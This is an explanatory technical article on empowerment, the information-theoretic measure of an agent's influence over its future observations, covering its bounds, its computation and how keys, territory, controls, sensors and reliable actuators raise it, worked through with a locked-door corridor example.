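# How far empowerment can grow: its capacity bound, the effect of acquiring resources, and the link to power-seeking theorems

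## What empowerment measures, and the example used throughout

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what the agent will observe some steps later. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot or a program, and its empowerment can be computed without knowing its goals. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of early work on the idea, opens by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open. They probably don't decide this by comparing the rest of their lives with and without the corkscrew, which would be an impossible calculation. Salge and colleagues suppose that people rely instead on roughly a preference for being prepared, and empowerment is an attempt to quantify that preparedness. They think the same preference explains why people would rather be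 rich than poor, or free than imprisoned.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the number in 2005, in a paper also titled *Empowerment*. Engineers who steer an adaptive system with a utility function (a rule that scores situations as better or worse) have to design a new function for each system and task, and the paper was meant to remove that need. Organisms face a similar problem, because death gives very sparse feedback and evolving populations are often small. Klyubin and colleagues conjectured that one utility function would serve any species, and that an individual could evaluate it from its own surroundings, without global knowledge of the world.

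Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv began with three quantities that clearly matter to their owners but are too specific to generalise: the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status in its group, and the money in a person's bank account. They argued that all three give their owners more options. More sugar lets the bacterium survive longer and so reach more places, higher status gives the chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and more money lets the person do more things. Their companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, offers a rule of thumb: if you don't know what to do, choose actions that lead to higher status, more power, money and control. These ideas motivate the definition of empowerment but are not results. The definition doesn't mention money or status, so whether a particular resource increases empowerment has to be calculated.

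### From counting options to channel capacity

Counting the available actions is an obvious but unreliable way to measure options. Players of the board game Othello do something like this when they prefer positions that leave them more legal moves. The count can mislead because several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues point out in the companion paper that an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation has no control over the world whatsoever.

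Whether two results count as the same depends on what the agent observes. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if the agent observes only the page, but different results if it also observes the feeling in its hands. Anyone computing empowerment therefore has to fix the sensor first. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this an explicit part of the definition, with a sensor matrix that selects the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control.

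A state is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment, and an action is a move available to the agent in that state. The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent acts before we observe the result. With a horizon of n, the agent's input is a sequence of n actions, which we can treat as a single large action. The reachable set is the set of distinct observable states the agent can be in at the horizon.

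Three quantities from Claude Shannon's information theory then do the work. Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome S before one sees it:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of outcome s and the sum runs over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a uniform choice among eight outcomes has 3 bits. Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once one knows the action A:

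I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when the action is known. Suppose a panel has two buttons and each triggers the same fair coin toss. The outcome has 1 bit of entropy, but knowing which button someone pressed removes none of it, so the mutual information is 0. Two states are reachable, but the choice of button has no influence on which one occurs.

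Mutual information depends on how often the agent picks each action. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest value that any choice of action probabilities can achieve, and empowerment is the channel capacity from action sequences to the observed state at the horizon:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s), with the maximum over all probability distributions p(a₁, …, aₙ)

Here s is the agent's starting state. The term "capacity" comes from telecommunications, where it means the highest rate at which a noisy line can reliably carry messages. The agent's actions correspond to the sender, and its later observation corresponds to the receiver.

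The example is an agent with four actions and a horizon of one step. Actions 1 and 2 both lead to outcome x, action 3 leads to y, and action 4 leads to z. Each action always leads to the same outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. If the agent picks its four actions with equal probability, x occurs half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each, which gives 1.5 bits. The mutual information is highest when the three outcomes are equally likely, which happens when actions 3 and 4 each have probability one third and actions 1 and 2 share the remaining third in any proportion. This maximum, log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits, is the agent's empowerment. Counting actions would give 2 bits, which is too high because the agent can reach only three distinguishable outcomes.

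The gap between 1.5 and 1.58 is small, but it can be much larger in other environments. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes a state with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one outcome and the last to another. With equal probabilities the mutual information is about 0.08 bits, but the capacity is 1 bit because the agent can produce either outcome. The paper also describes a three-state environment in which one state has no exit. From a neighbouring state, the agent has two distinct choices at one step, worth 1 bit. At five steps there are 32 action sequences, many of which end in the trap, and the mutual information under equal probabilities drops to about 0.19 bits (converted from the paper's figures). The capacity is still 1 bit, because it uses the probabilities that maximise the mutual information, and these can give both outcomes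 equal weight however many sequences end in the trap.

### A corridor with a locked door

The example used throughout is a corridor of 32 cells, numbered 0 to 31. At each step the agent can move one cell left, move one cell right, or stay. There is a locked door between cells 15 and 16, and a key in cell 0. The agent picks up the key when it enters cell 0 and can pass through the door from then on. If the agent tries to move into an end wall, or through the door without the key, it stays where it is. The agent starts in cell 8 with a horizon of 23 steps, and it observes only its position.

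```
cell    0  . . .  8  . . .  15 | 16  . . .  31
       key      start         door
```

The reachable set is the 16 cells from 0 to 15. The agent can get to all of them without the key, because the farthest, cell 0, is 8 steps away and the agent can use up any spare steps by staying put. To reach cell 16, it must first walk 8 steps left to fetch the key at cell 0 and then 16 steps right. That takes 24 steps, one more than the horizon allows.

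The corridor is deterministic, so the conditional entropy is zero, as in the four-action case. The agent does best by making all 16 reachable cells equally likely, so its empowerment is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that, in a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. This logarithm is the state bound, and noise can only reduce empowerment below it. The number of action sequences is a poor guide to empowerment here, because all 3²³ of them (about 94 billion) lead to only 16 cells.

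The score of a cell depends on what the agent observes and on the horizon. The agent observes only its position, so holding the key does not count as a separate result. The key can matter only through the cells it opens. An agent that started in cell 8 with the key could reach all 32. With a horizon of 23 steps, the cells beyond the door add nothing to the score of cell 8, although the agent could reach them given more time. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes the horizon as the foresight of the measure, in the sense that a feature of the environment has no effect on the value until the agent's actions can reach it in time.

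### Scoring a state is not predicting behaviour

To realise its full 4 bits, the agent in cell 8 would have to pick one of the sixteen cells at random, each with probability 1/16, and walk there. This random choice is a way to measure how much the surroundings would respond if the agent were free to do anything, not a forecast of what it will do. In the 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues imagine taking the controller out of the agent and studying the empty shell that remains, the body in its environment. Salge and colleagues state that the distribution that achieves capacity differs from the one that governs the actions of an empowerment-driven agent.

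The confusion is easy to fall into, partly because both 2005 papers remark that the maximising distribution can be read as the one an agent should follow to inject the most information into its sensor. That reading holds only for an agent with that aim. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) points out that an agent must randomise its actions to achieve capacity, while an agent rationally pursuing a goal tends to act deterministically. Once the goal of a deterministic agent is known, its actions add no information.

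Potential empowerment is the most influence available from a state, and it is what "empowerment" means when the word stands alone. Effective empowerment is the influence that a particular set of behaviours exerts. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, credit the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy and rightly point out that recent work does not always observe it. In the corridor, an agent in cell 8 has a potential empowerment of 4 bits, however it behaves. If it always walks to cell 15, its effective empowerment is 0 bits, because its destination is certain. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between cell 0 and cell 15, its effective empowerment is 1 bit.

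The formal definitions in *The Geometry of Empowerment* differ from the one above in two ways. First, the agent chooses among "skills", ways of behaving that can respond to what it sees along the way, whereas the 2005 definition uses action sequences fixed in advance. Second, they measure the result at a random stopping time instead of after a set number of steps. Responding to observations can raise empowerment in a noisy world, but it makes no difference in the corridor, where the horizon is fixed and nothing unexpected happens.

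Potential empowerment is a number attached to a state. Every agent in that state with the same body and sensor has the same potential empowerment, whether or not it uses the number to choose its actions. An empowerment maximiser is an agent that chooses actions to be in states where the number is high. Jung and colleagues build the simplest kind, which at each step takes the action leading to the most empowered next state. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues define a more far-sighted one, whose policy (its rule for choosing actions) maximises the total potential empowerment of all the states it passes through, with later states counting for less. Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2005 that an agent could also raise its empowerment where it is, by modifying its own sensors and actuators, and the experiments in that first paper evolved both.

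*The Geometry of Empowerment* illustrates the difference with a hiker on a mountain from which many trails lead down. A policy that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because the most trails are open from there. Policies that maximise effective empowerment each descend from the peak by a different trail. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns the two kinds of policy into separately trained parts of one system. One part learns a repertoire of skills, which yields an estimate of how empowered each state is. The other learns to travel to states where that estimate is high.

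The figure of 4 bits doesn't determine whether the agent in cell 8 would ever go left to get the key. That depends on whether the agent maximises empowerment at all, how empowerment changes from cell to cell along the way, and how far ahead the agent looks when it compares cells.

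## How to compute the upper bound, and when the true value falls below it

The 4 bits for cell 8 came from counting cells, which works because the corridor has no noise. With noise, the true value can lie anywhere between zero and the figure that the count gives. The calculation is easiest in this order:

1. Fix what the agent observes at the end, the horizon n, and the actions available at each step.
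2. Count the reachable set. Call its size N.
3. Count the action sequences. If the agent has the same k actions at every step, their number M is kⁿ.
4. Take the smaller of log₂ N and log₂ M.
5. If the same actions can have different results on different occasions, correct for the noise.

The observation comes first because it determines which results count as different, as with the turned page. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a primer on information measures for groups, gives a very small example. Each site in a lattice has a spin, up or down, and can either flip it or leave it alone. If the neighbouring spins don't balance, flipping reverses the site's sensor reading, so the site has two distinguishable outcomes, or 1 bit. If they do balance, the reading is the same either way and the site has 0 bits.

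You can count the reachable states without listing every action sequence by starting from the present state, applying every available action, keeping the distinct results, and repeating this for n steps. States that look the same to the agent should be merged only after the last step, because they may lead to different places later.

### Why empowerment cannot exceed either count

Write A for the whole action sequence and S for the final observation. Mutual information has two equivalent forms:

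I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

Conditional entropy is never negative, so the first form gives I(A; S) ≤ H(S). The entropy of a variable with N possible values is at most log₂ N, because H(S) is the average of log₂(1/p(s)) and the logarithm is concave. The average is therefore at most the logarithm of the average of 1/p(s), which is itself at most N. So I(A; S) ≤ log₂ N for every way of choosing actions, including the one that maximises the mutual information, and empowerment is at most log₂ N, which is the state bound.

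The same argument applied to the second form gives I(A; S) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ M, which is the action bound.

The first form also proves that the state bound is exact in a deterministic world. Suppose we pick one action sequence for each reachable state and give each sequence probability 1/N. The final states are then equally likely, so H(S) = log₂ N, and H(S | A) = 0 because the sequence determines the final state. The mutual information is therefore log₂ N, which is the maximum by the proof above. Each sequence ends in only one state, so N can't exceed M, and the state bound is never the larger of the two bounds.

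The proofs also show when empowerment falls below each bound. It falls below the state bound when an action's result is uncertain, or when the agent cannot make all the reachable states equally likely. It falls below the action bound when different action sequences lead to results the agent can't tell apart.

### An open grid, and worlds with few actions

Take an open grid with no walls nearby and no noise. The agent observes its position and has five actions: it can move north, east, south or west, or stay. After five steps it can be in any cell at most five moves away. There are 4k cells exactly k moves away, so the count is

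N = 1 + 4 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 61

and empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. The number of action sequences is 5⁵ = 3,125, which gives an action bound of 11.6 bits. That is almost twice the true value, because most of the sequences are duplicates: north then east ends in the same cell as east then north.

Without a "stay" action, the agent has to move at every step, so after five steps it can't be in its starting cell or any other cell an even number of moves away. It can reach 36 cells instead of 61, which gives 5.17 bits.

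With a horizon of n steps, the open grid has 2n² + 2n + 1 reachable cells. Ten steps give 221 cells and an empowerment of 7.79 bits, while the action bound rises to 23.2 bits. Klyubin and colleagues note that empowerment in such a grid grows only logarithmically with the horizon. Doubling the horizon multiplies the number of cells by almost four, which adds just under 2 bits. Walls reduce the number of reachable cells. Salge and colleagues reproduce a map of five-step empowerment in a 10 by 10 maze, with values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable cells.

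The action bound is the lower of the two bounds when the agent has few actions or little time. With two actions and three steps there are 8 possible sequences, so empowerment is at most 3 bits in a world of any size. In a world with a million states, the bound from the number of states is much higher, at about 20 bits.

Noise can also make the reachable set larger than the number of sequences. Suppose each of the 8 sequences sends the agent to a random cell in its own separate region of 100 cells. The agent can reach 800 cells, so the state bound is 9.64 bits. The true value is 3 bits, because the final cell identifies the sequence, but the agent cannot control where in the region it lands.

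If every state attains the same upper bound, empowerment no longer distinguishes one state from another. Salge and colleagues give the example of a 100-step horizon in the same maze, where the agent can reach any of the 100 cells from any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. At the opposite extreme, an agent senses every action it has ever taken. Each action sequence then has a distinguishable result, so every state scores the logarithm of the number of sequences.

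### Correcting for noise

Noise can reduce empowerment to zero, as it did for the panel whose two buttons triggered the same coin toss. The same would happen if a trapdoor opened under the corridor agent at the last step and dropped it into one of the 32 cells at random. The state bound would be 5 bits, but H(S | A) would equal H(S), so empowerment would be zero.

There is a simple formula for milder noise if the errors are symmetric. Suppose the agent can aim at any of N states. It arrives with probability 1 − e, and with probability e it ends up in one of the other N − 1 states, each equally likely. For a known target, the uncertainty about the result has two parts. Whether an error occurred contributes

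H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

and, if one did, the identity of the wrong state contributes log₂(N − 1). The second part arises only a fraction e of the time. Aiming at all N states equally often makes all N results equally likely, so H(S) attains its maximum of log₂ N, and empowerment is

C = log₂ N − H(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

For 16 cells and an error rate of 0.1, the two corrections are 0.469 and 0.391 bits. That leaves about 3.14 bits instead of 4, as much as an agent would have with about 9 perfectly reliable destinations. Other error rates give these values for 16 cells:

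| Error rate e | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.01 | 3.88 |
| 0.1 | 3.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 |
| 15/16 | 0 |

At an error rate of 15/16, the agent is no more likely to hit its target than any other cell. An agent that always misses has slightly more empowerment, 0.09 bits, because the cell where it lands can't be the one it aimed at.

Empowerment depends on where errors land as well as how often they occur. If the 16 cells form a ring, one journey in ten might end in a cell next to the intended one, left or right with equal chance. A miss then leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about where the agent went, instead of log₂ 15 bits, and empowerment is 3.43 bits.

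Jung and colleagues calculate three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi that has six actions and moves in a random direction 20% of the time. There are 216 action sequences, so the action bound is 7.75 bits. The values they plot run from 1.55 to 2.75 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), or about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. Part of the gap comes from noise and part from sequences that duplicate one another. No short formula separates the two effects, because walls and passengers make the errors differ from state to state.

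### The general case: the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the capacity of any channel with finitely many inputs and outputs. It takes a table of p(s | a), the probability of each final observation s after each action sequence a. It then adjusts the probabilities of the action sequences until the mutual information between a and s stops rising.

1. Give every sequence the same probability, p(a) = 1/M. Other starting values also work, provided none is zero, because the later steps only multiply and can't revive a zero.
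2. Work out how often each observation occurs overall: q(s) = Σ p(a) p(s | a), summing over the sequences.
3. For each sequence, compute d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂[p(s | a) / q(s)], summing over the observations. This number is large when the results of a differ sharply from the overall mixture.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then divide them all by their total so that they sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. The current estimate of empowerment is Σ p(a) d(a).

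The base of the exponential in step 4 must match the base of the logarithm in step 3. Salge and colleagues state that they use base-2 logarithms throughout, but they print the update with the natural exponential. A program that copies this update literally takes larger steps than the algorithm prescribes.

In the earlier example of four actions and three outcomes, the algorithm finishes after one update. With equal starting probabilities, the two actions that share an outcome have d = 1 and the other two have d = 2, so the update gives the first two a probability of 1/6 each and the other two 1/3 each. These probabilities make the three outcomes equally likely and give the exact value, log₂ 3.

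A noisy case takes longer. Suppose an agent stands in front of a stiff door. Waiting always leaves it outside, and pushing gets it through half the time. There are two actions and two outcomes, so both bounds are 1 bit. If the agent chooses each action with equal probability, it ends up outside three quarters of the time, and step 3 gives d = 0.415 for waiting and 0.208 for pushing. The estimate is their average, 0.311 bits. After the update, the agent waits with probability 0.536 and the estimate rises to 0.317. The estimate converges on 0.322 bits, less than a third of either bound, when the agent waits 60% of the time and both actions have the same d.

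Jung and colleagues and Salge and colleagues both stop when the estimate changes by less than a chosen amount. A safer check is the gap between the current estimate and the largest d(a), because the true capacity always lies between them. This needs no extra computation. The largest d(a) is an upper bound because averaging the d(a) with the ideal action probabilities gives the capacity plus a term that is never negative, and an average can't exceed its largest member. In the door example, these bounds put the capacity between 0.311 and 0.415 bits after the first pass and between 0.317 and 0.381 bits after the second.

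The size of the table limits the method. Five steps in the open grid need 3,125 rows and 61 columns, but ten steps need almost ten million rows. Merging sequences that have identical results can make the table much smaller without changing the capacity, though in noisy worlds few sequences have exactly identical results. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) judged that the calculation takes too much computation for a robot to run as it acts, and replaced it with a Gaussian approximation in *Efficient Empowerment*.

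### When later actions can react

So far the agent has committed to its whole sequence of actions before taking the first step, which is called open-loop control. Closed-loop empowerment allows later actions to depend on what the agent observes. For example, suppose the agent enters a red or a blue room with equal probability at the first step, then presses one of two buttons at the second. In the red room the left button leads to x and the right button to y, and in the blue room they are swapped. An agent that commits in advance ends in x half the time whichever button it chooses, so its empowerment over the final state is 0 bits. If it can see the room before pressing, it can reach x or y at will, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

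Once actions respond to observations, the ordinary mutual information between the two no longer measures influence. An agent that simply copies a series of coin tosses shares a lot of information with them but doesn't affect them. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, set out the remedy that Capdepuy adopted, directed information, which counts only what past and present actions add to the prediction of each new observation:

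I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁), summed over the steps t = 1 to T

Closed-loop empowerment is the largest value of this sum over all rules for choosing actions from what has happened so far. It is at most T log₂ |A|, where |A| is now the number of actions available at each step. The bound holds because directed information never exceeds ordinary mutual information, which cannot exceed the entropy of the T actions, and that entropy is at most T log₂ |A|.

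The formula also treats the whole path, or trajectory, as the result instead of only the final state. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues both measure influence over trajectories. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that in a deterministic world, the value is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. In the open grid, each of the five actions leads to a different next cell, so the path reveals every action and all 3,125 paths are distinguishable. The same agent has 5.93 bits over its final position and 11.6 bits over its trajectory. As in the corridor, feedback adds nothing. If only the final state counts, the state bound still applies however the agent reacts.

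It is less clear how much feedback matters outside toy examples. Salge and colleagues expected it to make little difference in most scenarios. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, built a world where it makes a large difference. A narrow corridor opens into a square with a chequered floor, where only left and right moves are safe on one colour and only up and down moves on the other. A wrong move sends the agent to a trap from which it rarely escapes. Valid moves sometimes fail, so an agent that acts without observing its surroundings soon loses track of which colour it is standing on. Gregor and colleagues computed exact open-loop empowerment for sequences of one to six actions. It was low in the square and fell as the sequences grew longer. Agents that could react to what they observed learned to reach many parts of the square. Because the world was designed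 so that acting without feedback would fail, the result is evidence that the open-loop value can be far too low, but not that it usually is.

Reacting to observations also limits the influence that an agent actually exerts. Abel and colleagues define plasticity as the influence of observations on an agent's actions. They prove that, for a given agent and environment over the same stretch of time, the sum of empowerment and plasticity cannot exceed the smaller of two logarithms, one for the possible observations and one for the possible actions. If plasticity reaches this limit, empowerment is zero.

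### Continuous states

Counting distinct outcomes fails when the state is a real number, such as the angle of a robot's joint, because even a short interval contains infinitely many values. Suppose an agent can choose any real number as its action and its sensor returns exactly that number. It can then send itself a message of any length in the decimal places, and Salge and colleagues show that the capacity is infinite. In a computer simulation, the count is finite but doesn't distinguish between states. Two action sequences rarely produce exactly the same floating-point number, so almost every sequence counts as a separate result and every state gets the full action bound. Jung and colleagues deal with this by adding a little random noise to the simulated movement, which they interpret as limited precision in acting or sensing.

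Noise alone isn't enough, because an agent of unlimited strength could space its actions so far apart that the noise never confused them. With a limit on strength as well, there is a formula for the simplest case. Let S = gA + Z, where g is the gain of the actuator and Z is Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with variance σ². Let the average of A² be at most P, which engineers call the power. Then

C = ½ log₂(1 + g²P / σ²)

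A Gaussian variable with variance v has entropy ½ log₂(2πe v), the most any variable with that variance can have. The sensor reading has a variance of at most g²P + σ², and once the action is known, only the noise variance σ² remains. Subtracting the two entropies gives the formula.

If g²P is 15 times the noise variance, the capacity is ½ log₂ 16, or 2 bits. Doubling the power raises it to ½ log₂ 31, about 2.48 bits. Doubling the power never adds more than half a bit. Power is proportional to the square of force, so doubling the force quadruples the power and adds at most 1 bit.

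When an agent can push in several independent directions, there is one such term for each, and the agent's power is divided among them to make the sum as large as possible. Salge and colleagues print this sum with the gain unsquared, but it should be squared, as above. Because power is divided this way, the amount available can change which of two states scores higher. Suppose the noise variance is 1, state X has a single direction with g² = 4, and state Y has two directions with g² = 2 each. With P = 1, X has 1.16 bits and Y has 1 bit. With P = 4, X has 2.04 bits and Y has 2.32. Salge and colleagues describe a similar reversal in a simulated pendulum, where the upright position had the highest empowerment with a weak motor, and a stronger motor created a new peak around the hanging position.

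A sensor with limited resolution makes the number of distinguishable states finite again. If a joint can turn through 90 degrees and the sensor has 90 distinct readings, the state bound is 6.5 bits. The readings must come from the real sensor, because arbitrary rounding creates differences that don't exist. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the analyst rounds its position to whole numbers. The agent appears more empowered at 1.5 than at 1.0 only because 1.5 is next to a rounding boundary.

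### Where calculations usually go wrong

A common error is to count states that the agent cannot observe. Klyubin and colleagues put a box in a grid world in 2005, and Salge and colleagues reproduce the resulting empowerment maps. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, the map was flat, as if there were no box. When the agent could also sense the box, empowerment was higher in the cells near it. If the agent senses only its own position, counting the combined positions of agent and box gives a bound that is valid but too high.

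Another error is to mix horizons. The corridor agent needs a horizon of 39 steps to open the door and reach all 32 cells from cell 8, so 5 bits is too high for any shorter horizon. At 23 steps the value is 4 bits, and at 24 it is log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, because the agent can reach just one more cell, cell 16. Every state in a comparison needs the same horizon, and so do the two bounds computed for each state.

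The most serious mistake is to treat the bound as the true value. Doubling the reachable set raises the state bound by exactly 1 bit, but empowerment may fall. Suppose an agent that can reliably reach 16 destinations on foot acquires a vehicle that can reach 32, but one journey in five ends at a random wrong destination. If the agent must use the vehicle for every journey, the symmetric formula gives 3.29 bits, less than the 4 it had on foot. If it can still choose to walk, it keeps at least 4 bits, because adding an optional action cannot lower the maximum.

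## What territory, tools and independent controls each add

In a deterministic world, empowerment is log₂ N, where N is the size of the reachable set. If a resource changes the number of reachable outcomes from N to N′, it changes empowerment by

gain = log₂ N′ − log₂ N = log₂(N′ / N)

Both counts must use the same starting state, horizon and sensor. The gain depends on the ratio of the two counts, so sixteen new cells add 1 bit for an agent that could already reach 16, but only 0.02 bits for one that could already reach 1,024.

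For the corridor agent in cell 8 with a horizon of 23 steps, holding the key raises the number of reachable cells from 16 to 32, which adds log₂(32/16) = 1 bit. With noise, the gain is the difference between the capacities with and without the key. If one journey in ten ends at a random wrong cell, the formula for symmetric errors gives 3.14 bits without the key and 4.04 with it, a gain of about 0.90. The gain is smaller than 1 bit because the open door also gives the agent more wrong places to end up. If misses always stayed on the intended side of the door, the key would add the full bit.

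The value of the key also depends on the horizon. These are calculations for cell 8 without noise:

| Horizon | Cells without the key | Cells with the key | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 8 | 16 | 17 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 16 | 24 | 0.58 |
| 23 | 16 | 32 | 1.00 |
| 31 | 24 | 32 | 0.42 |
| 39 | 32 | 32 | 0 |

With a horizon of 7 steps, the agent can't get through the door in time, so the key is useless. With a horizon of 39 steps, the agent has time to fetch the key and still walk to the far end, so already having it makes no difference. A claim that a resource "adds 1 bit" should therefore state the horizon.

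### Territory adds outcomes, and independent controls multiply them

New territory gives the agent more places to end up, but it can end up in only one of them, so we add the counts. With 16 cells on each side of the door, the total is 32. A second extension of 16 cells would raise the total to 48 but add only 0.58 bits, and a third would add 0.42 bits.

An independent control is something the agent can set to any of its values whatever else it does. Suppose the corridor agent carries a lamp, can switch it on or off alongside each move, and can see whether it is lit. The agent can now end in each cell with the lamp on or off, so 16 outcomes become 32 and the lamp adds 1 bit. If the agent also has the key, the lamp doubles 32 outcomes to 64, which again adds 1 bit. Unlike territory, the lamp adds the same amount however much the agent already has.

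In information theory, territory corresponds to a "sum" of two channels and the lamp to a "product", both of which Shannon studied in *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel*. *A Characterization of the Shannon Ordering of Communication Channels* (2017) defines a sum as two channels of which the sender uses exactly one each time, and a product as two channels that the sender uses at once. The rules for sums and products also work with noise, when counting outcomes is no longer enough.

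For a sum, let C₁ and C₂ be the capacities of the two regions, and let the agent choose the first with probability p. If it can reliably enter either region and see which one it is in, the choice of region carries information of its own. The total is

H(p) + p C₁ + (1 − p) C₂

The best p is proportional to 2 to the power C₁, and the maximum is

C = log₂(2^C₁ + 2^C₂)

In the corridor, each side of the door has 4 bits, so the formula gives log₂(16 + 16), or 5 bits. One bit comes from choosing the side and 4 from choosing the cell.

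*On the Additivity of Optimal Rates for Independent Zero-Error Source and Channel* (2024) points out that it is suboptimal never to use a channel, even if its own capacity is zero. For example, suppose the door opens onto a hall of 100 cells where a strong wind blows the agent to a random cell. The agent has no control inside the hall, so C₂ is 0, and 2⁰ is 1. The hall counts as one extra outcome, and empowerment rises from 4 bits to log₂ 17, or 4.09. If the agent could walk to any cell in the hall within the horizon, the same 100 cells would add 2.86 bits, so the gain from a territory depends heavily on how well the agent can choose where to be in it.

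For a product of two channels, the capacities themselves add. If the noise in the two parts is independent and each part responds only to its own control, the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known is the sum of the two parts' uncertainties. The joint entropy of the results is at most the sum of their separate entropies, so the mutual information is at most C₁ + C₂. The agent reaches this bound by choosing the two inputs independently, each with the probabilities that maximize its own part's mutual information. *Entropy production in communication channels* (2023) states the rule for any number of channels whose inputs the sender sets at the same time.

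The difference between the two rules grows quickly with the number of objects. Fifteen separate switches have 2¹⁵ settings, or 32,768, so they can add 15 bits if the agent can set and see all of them. A stock of 15 identical units, where the agent sees only how many remain, has 16 possible readings, from 0 to 15, so it can add at most 4 bits. If the agent could tell the units apart and see exactly which ones were gone, the stock would also have 2¹⁵ readings and could add 15 bits.

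### When gains add exactly

The empowerment gains from different resources add up when the resources are separate channels. This means that the agent can operate each one without giving up anything on the others, each has its own effect, and the sensor reports all of these effects. If any of these conditions fails, the total gain usually differs from the sum of the separate gains.

Controls most often compete for time. Suppose the corridor lamp starts off and switching it takes a whole step. Without the key, the agent can reach every available cell with steps to spare, so the lamp still adds 1 bit. With the key, walking to cell 31 takes all 23 steps, so the agent can't also light the lamp there. That leaves 63 outcomes instead of 64, and the lamp adds 0.98 bits.

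The loss is larger when there are many controls and only a few steps in which to use them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues analyse a board of m switches on which a person can flip at most one switch per step. Over T steps, the person has T log₂(m + 1) bits of influence over the trajectory, which is 9 bits for 7 switches and 3 steps. This includes influence over the order of the flips as well as the result. If only the final setting matters, the person can change at most 3 of the 7 switches, which gives 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 settings, or 6 bits. Seven switches that could all be set at once would give 7 bits. With three steps, an eighth switch would raise the number of settings to 93 and add 0.54 bits, compared with 1 bit if all the switches could be set at once.

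How much a resource adds can also depend on what the agent already holds. If the corridor door had two locks with different keys, either key alone would add nothing, but the pair would add 1 bit. If the door had a single lock and the agent acquired two copies of its key, the first would add 1 bit and the second nothing.

A sensor can give the same reading for different effects in the world. An agent that controls two equally bright lamps but senses only their total brightness can tell whether none, one or both are lit. Its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, although the lamps have four settings.

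### Better sensors and more reliable actuators

A better sensor can raise empowerment while the world and the agent's body stay the same. If the corridor agent's sensor reported only pairs of cells (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on), the agent without the key could produce 8 different readings, so its empowerment would be 3 bits. A sensor that reported the exact cell would raise its empowerment to 4 bits.

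The choice of sensor can also change how much empowerment another resource adds. Suppose the agent in cell 8 sees both its position and whether it is carrying the key. If it starts without the key, it can end in any of cells 1 to 15 without the key or any of cells 0 to 15 with it, which makes 31 outcomes, or 4.95 bits. If it starts with the key and can't put it down, it has 32 outcomes, or 5 bits. Starting with the key therefore adds only 0.05 bits, compared with 1 bit when the agent saw only its position. The gain is smaller because, although the key still opens the door, an agent that starts with it can't choose whether to pick it up.

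More reliable actuators increase empowerment by making the results of actions easier to tell apart. For 16 cells, cutting the symmetric error rate from 10% to 1% raises empowerment from 3.14 to 3.88 bits. This 0.74-bit gain requires no new cells and is not much less than the 0.90 bits that the key adds at the 10% error rate. Perfect actuators would add only another 0.12 bits.

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, measured this effect in a small simulated world where an agent moves left or right around a ring. The agent had the same moves at all three skill levels, but they went wrong less often at higher levels. Actions used up no resources, and the observation was the agent's position after two steps. Median empowerment rose from 0.73 bits at the lowest skill level to 1.00 at the middle one and 1.34 at the highest.

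In their first paper, Klyubin and colleagues let an evolutionary algorithm redesign an agent's sensor, and then its actuator, while the world stayed the same. The world was an infinite grid with one signal source. The sensor had up to 20 sampling points around the agent and reported only which point received the strongest signal, so empowerment could not exceed log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. At each of four steps, the agent could stay still or move one cell, which let it reach 41 cells on open ground. When the agent started at the source or 10 cells to one side of it, the best evolved sensors reached the 4.32-bit limit. When it started 20 cells from the source along both axes, the best sensor gave 2.81 bits, because the agent could reach just as many cells but the sensor could distinguish fewer of them.

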